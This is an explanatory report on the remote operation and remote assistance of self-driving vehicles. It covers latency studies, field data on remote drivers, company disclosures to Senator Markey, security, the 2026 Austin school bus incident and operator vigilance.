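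A driver can make up for a known delay by going more slowly. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, proposes software that recommends a lower speed as the latency rises. For braking alone, a remote driver with a steady delay of 0.3 seconds would need to slow only to about 27 mph to stop in the same distance as a seated driver at 30 mph, given the brakes and the one-second reaction time assumed above.

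### Why a changing delay is harder to handle

Steering is more sensitive to delay than braking because the driver makes many small corrections, each of which depends on seeing the effect of the last. If a car drifts to the left, the remote driver steers to the right, but for a moment nothing changes on the screen. A driver who responds by steering further will swing the car too far, and may then overcorrect in the other direction.

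Khalil and Kwon measured this effect without a human driver. In 180 simulator runs over routes with bends and right-angle turns, a program used only delayed camera images to keep a car in its lane at 30 km/h. With a one-way video delay of 150 ms, the car completed every route. At 225 ms, it completed fewer than half because it began to weave. Delaying the steering commands as well made it fail sooner.

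A person might do better than this program by slowing down before a bend, or worse because people also need time to react, so the figures are not a limit for human drivers. But they show that a control system can go from reliable to unusable when the delay grows by only 75 ms, so a company should not assume that a slightly worse connection will make driving only slightly worse.

A driver can get used to a constant delay by making a small correction and waiting for its effect before making another. If the delay keeps changing, the driver can't know how long to wait. A driver who has learned to wait 0.3 seconds will correct again too early when the delay rises to 0.5 seconds, and the two corrections will add up. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the research, calls effective driving nearly impossible when latency is both long and variable.

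Designers can make the delay steadier by holding back pictures that arrive early so that each one appears after the same interval, but this makes every picture as late as the slow ones. Another option is a predictive display, which shows where the car probably is now rather than where it was when the camera took the picture. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) describes an experiment in which 29 people drove a simulated city route with a delay of 150 ms, with and without such a display, and with a delay of 50 ms for comparison. Software can predict the car's movement fairly well because it receives the driver's commands, but it has much less information for predicting the movement of a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

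### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

People often cite a delay of 300 ms as the point at which remote driving becomes dangerous. The figure goes back to *Teleoperation*, a simulator study by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019). According to Neumeier's later thesis, 28 licensed drivers sat in front of three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove round pylons, along a winding road and into a parking space, each time with no added delay, a small one or a large one.

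The small delay added 150 ms in each direction (300 ms round trip), and the large one added 300 ms (600 ms round trip). The simulator contributed another 67 ms. On the pylon course, the typical average speed fell from 20 km/h without added delay to 18 km/h with the small delay and 15 km/h with the large one. Drivers also left their lane significantly more often with the large delay. On the winding road, they did about as well with the small delay as with none, but worse with the large one. Delay made no significant difference to parking, probably because drivers parked at around 4 km/h.

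The drivers also found the task more tiring with delay, and their median score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 4.5 without added delay to 7.5 with the small delay and 13 with the large one. Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms should be sufficient for skilled, trained remote drivers, but warned that even the small delay could be too much on a course like the one with the pylons. The participants had done only a practice drive beforehand, so the conclusion about trained drivers is an extrapolation, and Neumeier calls the results first tendencies.

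In this study, 300 ms is therefore both the recommended upper limit for a round trip and the one-way delay at which driving clearly got worse. People who cite the study do not always distinguish the two. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues list the delays as 0, 150 and 300 ms without saying that each applied in both directions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary by Senator Edward J. Markey's office of his inquiry, cites the study as evidence that 300 ms is dangerous, then compares that figure with the companies' one-way delays. If the return trip takes as long, a one-way delay of 250 ms makes a round trip of 500 ms, which exceeds the recommended limit even though 250 ms looks acceptable next to 300 ms.

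The same study is one of the few to have compared a constant delay with a varying one. Drivers experienced the varying delay on a different, longer road, where the one-way delay changed from section to section, between 0 and 250 ms. Neumeier expected the varying delay to be worse, as earlier researchers had found, but could not confirm it. The comparison was weak because the roads differed and because the delay changed only between sections, whereas the delay on a mobile network can change from one moment to the next. The argument that varying delay is harder for drivers remains convincing, but this experiment neither supports nor refutes it.

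Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay together with poor video, since a weak mobile signal tends to cause both. Their 25 participants each completed five simulator drives with the kinds of obstacles an automated driving system needs help with, including a construction site, a faulty traffic light and pedestrians stepping into the road. In four drives, the researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and used either a moderate or a very low video data rate. The fifth had no added delay and the best picture.

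Longer delay and worse video each increased the strain on the drivers and made their driving modestly worse. With 300 ms of added delay, people drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition when the video was moderate, but not when it was at its worst. This suggests that a company can make a slow connection easier to cope with by protecting video quality.

Even without added delay, the system in this experiment took about 413 ms in a round-trip test, which is more than Neumeier's limit, and the other conditions came to roughly 500 to 700 ms. The study therefore compares slow connections with slower ones and cannot show how much a fast one would have helped. Similar driving speeds also do not prove similar safety, because a driver who fails to notice a hazard will not slow down for it.

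### Remote drivers on real streets

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) uses field data from Vay to show which mistakes people make when they drive remotely in traffic. The data cover 14,292 km of training drives in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024, all with a safety driver in the car. The 25 remote drivers drove in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and averaged 13 mph.

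The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. In 38% of these cases, the remote driver had not responded in time to other road users or obstacles. In 22%, the car was about to leave its lane, usually to the left, and in 19%, the remote driver braked too late for a sign or signal.

Drivers with less than 200 km of experience covered 29% of the distance but accounted for 77% of the late-braking cases. In nearly all such cases, the driver had seen the stop sign or traffic light and called it out, but still did not brake soon or hard enough. The driver could see well enough and was paying attention, but lacked a sense of how quickly the car was slowing, which a driver in the seat gets partly from their own body.

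The drivers' answers fit this explanation. In Hans and Adamy's survey of 19 remote drivers, 58% described braking as a challenge, more than any other manoeuvre. More experienced drivers said they took their foot off the accelerator earlier or used the lines on the screen to judge where the car would stop. One with more than 3,000 km of practice called it "second nature".

Interventions became much less frequent over about the first 400 km and then levelled off. Training can therefore make up for part of what the remote driver lacks, at least if the equipment behaves the same way every day. But people who drive remotely only in rare emergencies, as Tesla's staff do, may never get the practice that made Vay's drivers better. Tesla's operators practise with simulated cases, but the company does not say how many kilometres they drive remotely.

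Most of the mistakes were minor. At least 104 of the 183 would have forced somebody else to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or would have been a minor rule violation, such as failing to stop at a stop sign. Hans and Adamy see a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases. They point out that a safety driver may step in when nothing would have happened.

These figures do not show whether remote driving is more dangerous than driving from the seat, because nobody recorded the same people driving the same streets from inside the car. The count also excludes takeovers caused by technical failures, such as a broken connection. Hans and Adamy suspect that latency contributed to some of the mistakes, especially in turns, but they did not compare the interventions with the delay at the time. Hans's employer, Vay, has an interest in showing that training solves the problem.

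### The companies' latency figures

Markey asked Aurora and six other companies how long a human takes to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act once the human responds. Their answers, and the messages that followed, mostly give the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote centre, which is much shorter.

| Company | Latency | What the figure measures |
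|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Median, one way, without the time to assign a request or answer it |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Usual range from the vehicle to the remote centre |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One way |
| Motional | 300 ms and 80 ms | From the vehicle to the centre, and from the centre to the vehicle |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Direction not stated |
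| Tesla, Aurora | No figure | – |

The numbers are hard to compare because a median measures the typical delay, while a worst case measures the delay on the slowest connections. Waymo's letter did not include a worst case. Motional's figures are the most informative because they cover both directions, for a total of 380 ms. The direction that carries the video is slower, as it was with the Prius.

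Senator Edward J. Markey's staff treat the latency gap between Waymo's domestic and foreign centres as evidence against the company's claim that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. Waymo replies that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 ms to travel the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, so distance probably explains at least half of the extra 100 ms, but it explains very little within the United States.

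Most of these delays would be worrying in remote driving. They matter less for companies whose staff only give advice, since another 100 ms makes little difference in an exchange that takes seconds. Tesla's missing latency figure is the most important gap in the table, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that said its staff may drive a car directly.

### Starting from standstill, speed caps and connection checks

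Tesla's staff may take direct control only when every other kind of help has failed and the automated driving system grants access. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla gives a stricter rule, that direct control begins only when the car is stationary. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla says it needs this ability to move a car stuck in an awkward place without waiting for a first responder or an employee to move it by hand.

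A remote driver who takes over a moving car has to understand the scene and control the car at the same time, using images that are already out of date. If the car is standing still, the driver can look around first and decide not to move it. A stationary car can still be hit from behind, but the driver's first mistake will not happen at speed.

The speed cap limits how far the car can travel before a command takes effect. At 10 mph it covers 1.3 m in 0.3 seconds, and even with a 0.75-second delay, as in the 5G steering tests, it covers only 3.4 m. The experimenters arrived at a similar limit of 20 km/h, or about 12 mph.

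The speed cap mainly reduces the harm a mistake does, since a low speed does not make the driver's mistakes less likely. In Las Vegas, 61% of the interventions for a late response to other road users or obstacles happened below 6 mph, as did 44% of those in which the car was about to leave its lane. Many of these happened at junctions and in turns, where people drive slowly because the situation is complicated. A car that needs a remote driver to rescue it is likely to be in a complicated situation too.

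A connection check prevents a remote driver from setting off with a poor link, but it cannot guarantee that the link will stay good. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection, so the car has to keep checking while it moves. Khalil and Kwon's test program, for instance, detected when its latest picture was too old and had a safe-stop function for such cases. At 10 mph, a car can stop within a few metres, which makes a safe stop much easier than on a motorway.

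Waymo has built a tool with even tighter limits. If one of its cars stops in a traffic lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle, until it leaves the lane. When Waymo described the tool in February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

At 2 mph, a car moves only 27 cm during a 0.3-second delay, so latency is barely a concern. Other traffic is a bigger concern, because the car needs about 11 seconds to cover 10 m while vehicles approach at full speed. Moving the car this slowly is still better than leaving it in the lane until a crew arrives.

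Waymo says it has never used remote driving. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, this tool would count as remote driving if the employee's command goes directly to the steering and motor, however slow and short the movement. Waymo's description does not make clear whether it does.

### Why remote control adds a security risk

Attackers can target any car with a network connection, but they have more to gain from one that accepts steering and pedal commands over that connection. An attacker who can pass for an authorised employee could do whatever that employee can do, and a dishonest employee could misuse the same access without having to break in.

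Aurora avoids this risk by giving its trucks no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, and the company concludes that neither its own staff nor outsiders can drive one remotely. This is a strong argument against building remote driving, but leaving it out is not complete protection. An attacker who changed a truck's software might be able to add it, though that is harder than misusing a control that already exists.

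A company that allows remote driving has to rely on controlling who can use it. Tesla encrypts the connection and requires staff to confirm their identity with a physical device before connecting to a car. May Mobility does not allow remote driving, but its vehicles reject unauthorised or expired commands, so an attacker cannot record a valid command and send it again later. Waymo limits each staff account to the tools for which the employee has a certificate, and employees cannot change these limits.

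Limits that the car itself enforces are a second line of defence. If the onboard software enforces the 10 mph cap, someone using a stolen account still cannot drive faster, whereas an attacker who gets past the operations centre can also bypass a cap that exists only there. Tesla says the cap is enforced but does not explain where.

An attacker who can slow down or block the connection could make remote driving unsafe without taking control of the car or reading any messages. Encryption hides the content of the video and prevents others from altering it unnoticed, but it does not make the video arrive on time. In Khalil and Kwon's simulation, the car began to fail with only another 75 ms of delay. As with an ordinary bad connection, the protection is for the car to stop when it detects that its information or commands are late.

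Remote assistance carries some of these risks too. The automated driving system may refuse a false suggestion, but in California it has to obey a false stop command. An attacker who could send that command to a whole fleet could block a city's streets without steering any of the cars. Companies have to protect the stop command as carefully as they would protect remote steering controls, while keeping it quick enough for an employee to use in an emergency.

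## How a remote assistant advises a vehicle that drives itself

At most companies, remote staff only give advice, which the automated driving system can reject. The companies say this ability to reject advice protects against human error. In January 2026, however, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

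### What leads a vehicle to request help

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* outlines the three steps of remote assistance in the industry's 2023 best practice: the vehicle collects data from its sensors, a trigger causes it to request help, and the assistant responds. In one example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. An assistant looks at the vehicle's images and confirms that it may follow the lines, and the vehicle drives round the equipment by itself.

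AVSC describes triggers for remote assistance as conditions beyond what the system is designed to handle. Companies also use less urgent triggers. Waymo writes in its letter to Senator Markey that a car may request help as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally request a "confirmation check", according to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. These checks add little work on a quiet day, but in a power cut many cars reach dark junctions at once, and optional requests may delay answers to cars that need help.

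May Mobility uses assistants when a vehicle proposes an action that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Aurora gives the example of an unusual road closure.

The situations that trigger remote assistance change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Motional does not break down the other interactions. If other companies follow the same path, the remaining questions for remote assistants will probably be less about getting around objects and more about how to interpret a scene.

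### What the assistant sees and answers

According to Waymo, its remote assistants see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the pictures to see how the situation arose. Zoox's assistants can also hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see the vehicle's planned next move. The 3D model helps the assistant find out what has confused the car, but it omits any object the car failed to detect, so the assistant has to compare the model with the camera pictures.

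In the simplest cases, a remote assistant confirms or corrects the software's interpretation of a scene. For example, a Waymo car that reaches an odd arrangement of traffic cones may prompt an assistant to identify which lane they close. An assistant can also choose between options or approve a plan. Motional's staff might replace a vehicle's plan to wait in a busy pick-up area with two lane changes that take it round the queue. In the most complex situations, a Waymo assistant draws a suggested path for the car.

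Waymo's assistants also do minor jobs, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. They must pass a test for each type of request before they can handle it. Waymo measures how often they are correct and how long they take. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have had more training. Measuring speed could tempt assistants to answer before they have looked properly, though the penalty for mistakes discourages this.

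### What the vehicle does while it waits

A remote assistant takes seconds on average to answer a car's request, but Waymo says its cars keep working on the problem and resolve "a vast majority" of requests before the answer arrives.

This suggests that Waymo's cars request help early, often in situations that clear up when a lorry moves or the car gets a better view. The assistants' answers may still matter, because the cars resolve the easier questions themselves and the answers that arrive in time will mostly concern situations that stayed unclear. Waymo gives no percentage and, like the other companies, does not publish how often its cars request help. It also does not say whether the majority includes routine checks as well as questions about driving, or how often the cars resolved a question correctly.

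Companies also have to plan for requests that nobody answers. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety, and the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles have usually stopped or slowed to a very low speed by the time an assistant helps them. If the assistant cannot solve the problem, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition and Motional may send somebody to it.

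A vehicle that meets Aurora's requirement does not need an answer from the remote assistant to stay safe, but an answer can still make it less safe by causing it to abandon the cautious behaviour it had selected.

### How the vehicle checks an answer

May Mobility writes that its driving system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo says its system rejects unsafe path suggestions and that the company tests this in every software release. Zoox makes the broadest promise, that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant was looking at outdated images.

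A vehicle can check a path sent by a remote assistant against its own measurements of the space around it. It can calculate where its body would be at each moment, predict where nearby people and vehicles will be, and reject the path if they would come too close. It can repeat the calculation as it moves, so it can stop for a cyclist who appears after the assistant has sent the path.

An assistant's answer about what a scene means is much harder for the vehicle to check. The vehicle often sends the question because its own software can't interpret the scene with confidence, so it has little independent information for catching a mistake. Zoox's vehicle, for instance, can detect that guidance conflicts with reality only if it has already interpreted the scene fairly accurately.

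The table gives examples of what a vehicle can check by itself and what it may have to accept from the assistant.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the vehicle can check | What it may have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a reading of the scene | Whether a school bus has its stop signals on | Whether anything is in the way | Whether it must wait although nothing is in the way |
| Choosing an option | Which lane a row of cones closes | Whether the lane is empty as far as the sensors reach | Whether the lane is closed further on |
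| Approving an exception | Driving on the shoulder to pass roadworks | Whether the shoulder is clear and wide enough | Whether traffic may really use the shoulder here |
| Proposing a path | A route round a blocked lane | Whether it would hit anything on the way | Whether the route leads somewhere it should not go, such as a fire scene |

### Advice or command

A remote assistant cannot override a vehicle that is allowed to reject instructions. Suppose the software wrongly classifies steam from a manhole as a solid object. The assistant can see that it is steam, but a vehicle that never drives towards a detected object will stay where it is until the steam clears or someone retrieves the vehicle. Motional accepts this limitation, and its vehicles do not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant suggests.

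If the vehicle must obey the remote assistant, the assistant can get it moving immediately, but can also send it into a person after mistaking that person for steam. This trade-off remains even if the instruction is called "advice", because the more weight the vehicle gives the assistant's answer, the more useful the assistant becomes and the more damage a wrong answer can do.

Designers can make a vehicle obey some instructions outright and check others for safety first. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the technical supervisor, its equivalent of a remote assistant, deactivate the vehicle at any time, but requires the vehicle to reject a suggested manoeuvre that would endanger people. This is sensible because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than an unsafe start, although the difference in danger is smaller on a tram line or a motorway.

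Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long worked on self-driving car safety, objects to calling this work advice. He had welcomed the 2023 best practice as "useful and timely" and agreed with it that frequent requests for help were not a safety problem, but his essay *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is much more critical. It lists decisions that an assistant may have to make, including whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, when a vehicle may enter the opposing lane, and whether it can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Koopman argues that what matters is whether these decisions can harm road users, not whether the assistant has a steering wheel.

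In February 2026, a Waymo representative told a Senate committee that an assistant's information is "just one additional input". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. The comparison is loose, since an accelerator works continuously and nobody expects the car to evaluate the pedal's input. It fits better when a vehicle has no independent reason to reject the assistant's advice.

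Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for the tens of seconds while it is getting help. At that level, a human supervises the automation throughout and shares the driving task. This does not describe the assistant's job very well, because someone who answers one question is not supervising the car. But Koopman is right that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done something drivers normally do.

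In January 2024, a Waymo car that had stopped at a junction in San Francisco began to move forward while the light was red, according to the company's crash report to NHTSA (2024). A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it. No injuries were reported. Koopman attributes the car's movement to an incorrect command from a remote operator, and presumes that the rider was reacting to the car. A check for obstacles is no substitute for a correct answer from the operator, because a junction can be empty while the light is red.

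### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. From September 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin sometimes failed to do this. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users, some that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles.

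Eight weeks later, a Waymo car passed another bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the incident (HWY26FH007) and describes the sequence of events in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

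At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no divider between the two directions, and a speed limit of 35 mph. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way in the left-hand through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

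Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo, now stopped, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

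The report does not explain the assistant's answer. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could refer to either. Flashing lights can also look dark in a single picture, and seeing other cars drive past may have led the assistant to think that traffic did not have to stop. Better wording and a few more seconds of video would guard against the first two possibilities.

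It is also unclear why the car sent the question. In the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) writes that the passing cars prompted it. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the system queried a correct decision because other drivers broke the law.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the staff without US licences work in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several other vehicles passed before the assistant answered.

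### Waymo's response and the later investigations

In November, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, but Waymo refused. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said there had been no collisions and that the company was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

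Peña's comparison may be correct, since the district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Peña's statement did not give.

After the preliminary report appeared in March, Waymo said it appreciated the NTSB's work and would continue to cooperate. It was also running tests with the district's buses to better understand their stop-arm light patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agency expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

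Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added another incident to its investigation after a Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

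NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Some of them may have had the old cause, but the incident of 12 January points to a different one, an assistant telling the car that there is no active school bus. A software change that stops the car from factoring in whether it would block a bus does not prevent that error.

### Testing the promise to reject unsafe advice

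Markey's office concludes that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office attributes this assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's published letter describes limits on what its staff can command rather than the vehicle's ability to reject unsafe advice.

The case is consistent with Waymo's narrower promise that its system refuses unsafe path suggestions, since the assistant did not suggest a path and the lane ahead of the car was apparently clear. But it contradicts the broader promise, because the assistant's answer was wrong and the car accepted it, which led the car to do something illegal and potentially dangerous. The car would also have been safer with no answer, provided it had stayed where it was.

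Waymo could reply that the car's collision avoidance was still working. In its recall report about the earlier incidents, it wrote that the sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past the buses. That does offer protection, but a child can step out too late for any car to stop. School bus laws keep traffic still so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone braking in time. On 23 January, a nine-year-old ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told Shepardson that its car immediately braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit the child. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The braking probably prevented a much worse injury.

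A vehicle can follow a wrong answer without any malfunction. Suppose, for illustration, that its software considers it 70% likely that a bus has its signals on, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the assistant says "No", the probability that the signals are on falls to

(0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

A system set to proceed at 95% confidence or higher would therefore drive on, and about one in 22 cars that did so would pass a bus with active signals. The assistants in this example are reliable enough to justify the system's confidence, but a 95% threshold is too low when children may be crossing.

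If a second assistant, working independently, also said "No", the probability would fall to about 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people who look at the same unclear video could easily make the same mistake.

The designers could also require more evidence for permission to go than for an instruction to wait. A car that had stopped for a school bus would then stay until its own cameras showed that the stop arms had folded in or the bus had left, even if one assistant told it to go. It would sometimes wait behind a bus with a faulty signal, and somebody might have to intervene. This seems a minor drawback, since the law requires every driver in that position to wait.

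### The best practice and Waymo's audit

Two months before the incident, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a safety testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, visited an operations site for several days, and confirmed that the programme followed the 2023 best practice. Waymo adds in its letter to Markey that the audit also covered cybersecurity and checked whether staff were assisting vehicles remotely rather than driving them.

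The audit is better evidence than the company's word, but it could only be as demanding as the AVSC best practice it was based on. AVSC is a consortium of companies in the industry, and Aurora says it led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance. According to AutoVision News, the best practice treats remote assistance as "non-safety critical", and assistants are not expected to notice dangers and intervene. That is a reasonable description of someone who helps a stranded car find a way round a skip, but not of someone whose answer decides whether a car waits for children. It does not even fit the assistant in the best practice's own example, who allows a vehicle to drive where traffic normally may not.

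A company could therefore follow the best practice and still have assistants whose mistakes endanger people. Waymo announced that its procedures passed, but the announcement includes no figures for how often assistants answer wrongly or how often the cars catch the error.

In August 2026, AVSC published a second best practice, which covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance (AVSC, 2026). Better training should reduce mistakes, but Waymo's assistants already had to pass a test for each kind of request, and one of them still gave the wrong answer about the bus. An auditor could learn more by measuring mistakes directly. Waymo already trains its staff with recordings of real events, so the auditor could show assistants recordings of buses with their signals on and off, count the wrong answers, then feed those answers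 to the driving system in a simulator to see how many it rejects.

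## How many vehicles one person can look after

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, according to its letter to Senator Markey. That is roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant. One person could not watch 43 cars in traffic but may well be able to answer occasional requests for guidance from each of them.

Remote operators who watch a screen on which little happens gradually stop noticing things. Operators who instead answer requests know nothing about the scene when each request arrives, and they fall behind if too many arrive at once.

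### Why people who watch stop noticing

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people spent two hours watching a pointer jump round a blank dial once a second. They had to report the rare jumps that were twice as long. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

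Remote monitoring of a good driverless car would resemble Mackworth's task. The car handles nearly everything correctly, so the person monitoring it sees hours of uneventful traffic and perhaps a few seconds that matter. As the software improves, those seconds become rarer and therefore easier to miss.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it more reliably than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. The person also gets out of practice, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the task is harder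 than normal.

If the monitor relied on an alarm to know when to look, they would depend on the software to detect its own mistakes. Remote assistance that starts only on request has the same weakness.

A monitor can also look at the right screen without understanding what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A monitor who sees a cyclist but does not realize that the cyclist is about to turn left has only part of this awareness. Drivers keep their awareness up to date because they constantly need it to steer, whereas a monitor can lose track without any immediate consequence.

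Adding vehicles makes monitoring much harder. Suppose a monitor watches five cars and looks at each for five seconds in turn. Each car then goes unwatched for 20 seconds at a time, long enough to travel about 270 m at 30 mph. The monitor would probably notice a car that had been stationary for a minute, but would miss most hazards that develop within a few seconds.

### The crash in Tempe

A person can fail as a monitor even when watching only one car from its driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road.

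According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. They had also programmed the system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to prevent unnecessary braking, and by the end of that second it was too late to avoid her.

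The safety driver had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's supervision. Uber had recently reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one. It recorded the drivers on video but rarely checked the recordings. It also did too little to stop drivers from becoming complacent about the automation.

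Unlike a remote monitor, the safety driver had a direct view of the road, a brake pedal within reach and no transmission delay. The case shows that a person assigned to watch the road may not do so. It does not show how often monitors fail, and watching a programme on a phone is worse than ordinary inattention. Many safety drivers have also prevented crashes, but those cases get much less notice.

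Companies try to keep their remote staff attentive. May Mobility keeps personal phones out of reach and gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, according to its letter to Markey. Tesla uses software meant to detect inattention, and its operators typically work seven and a half hours with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

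A 12-hour shift would be alarming for someone who had to watch a road throughout. It is less so for Aurora's staff, who answer occasional requests, but they may still be tired when a difficult one arrives late in the shift. California limits remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles to 11 hours of driving within 14 hours on duty, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

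### How long it takes to understand a scene

Remote assistants do not have to stay alert for hours while watching one quiet road, but every request presents them with an unfamiliar scene. Shi and colleagues divide an operator's mental work into sensing, planning and acting. An attentive monitor has done much of the sensing before anything goes wrong, whereas an assistant has to do all of it after the request arrives.

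Some experiments suggest that people understand a road scene quickly. In *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (2020), Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues showed people short clips of real traffic. Participants in their early twenties needed about 0.2 seconds of video to detect a hazard and 0.4 seconds to choose which way to swerve. Those aged 55 to 69 needed about 0.4 and 0.6 seconds.

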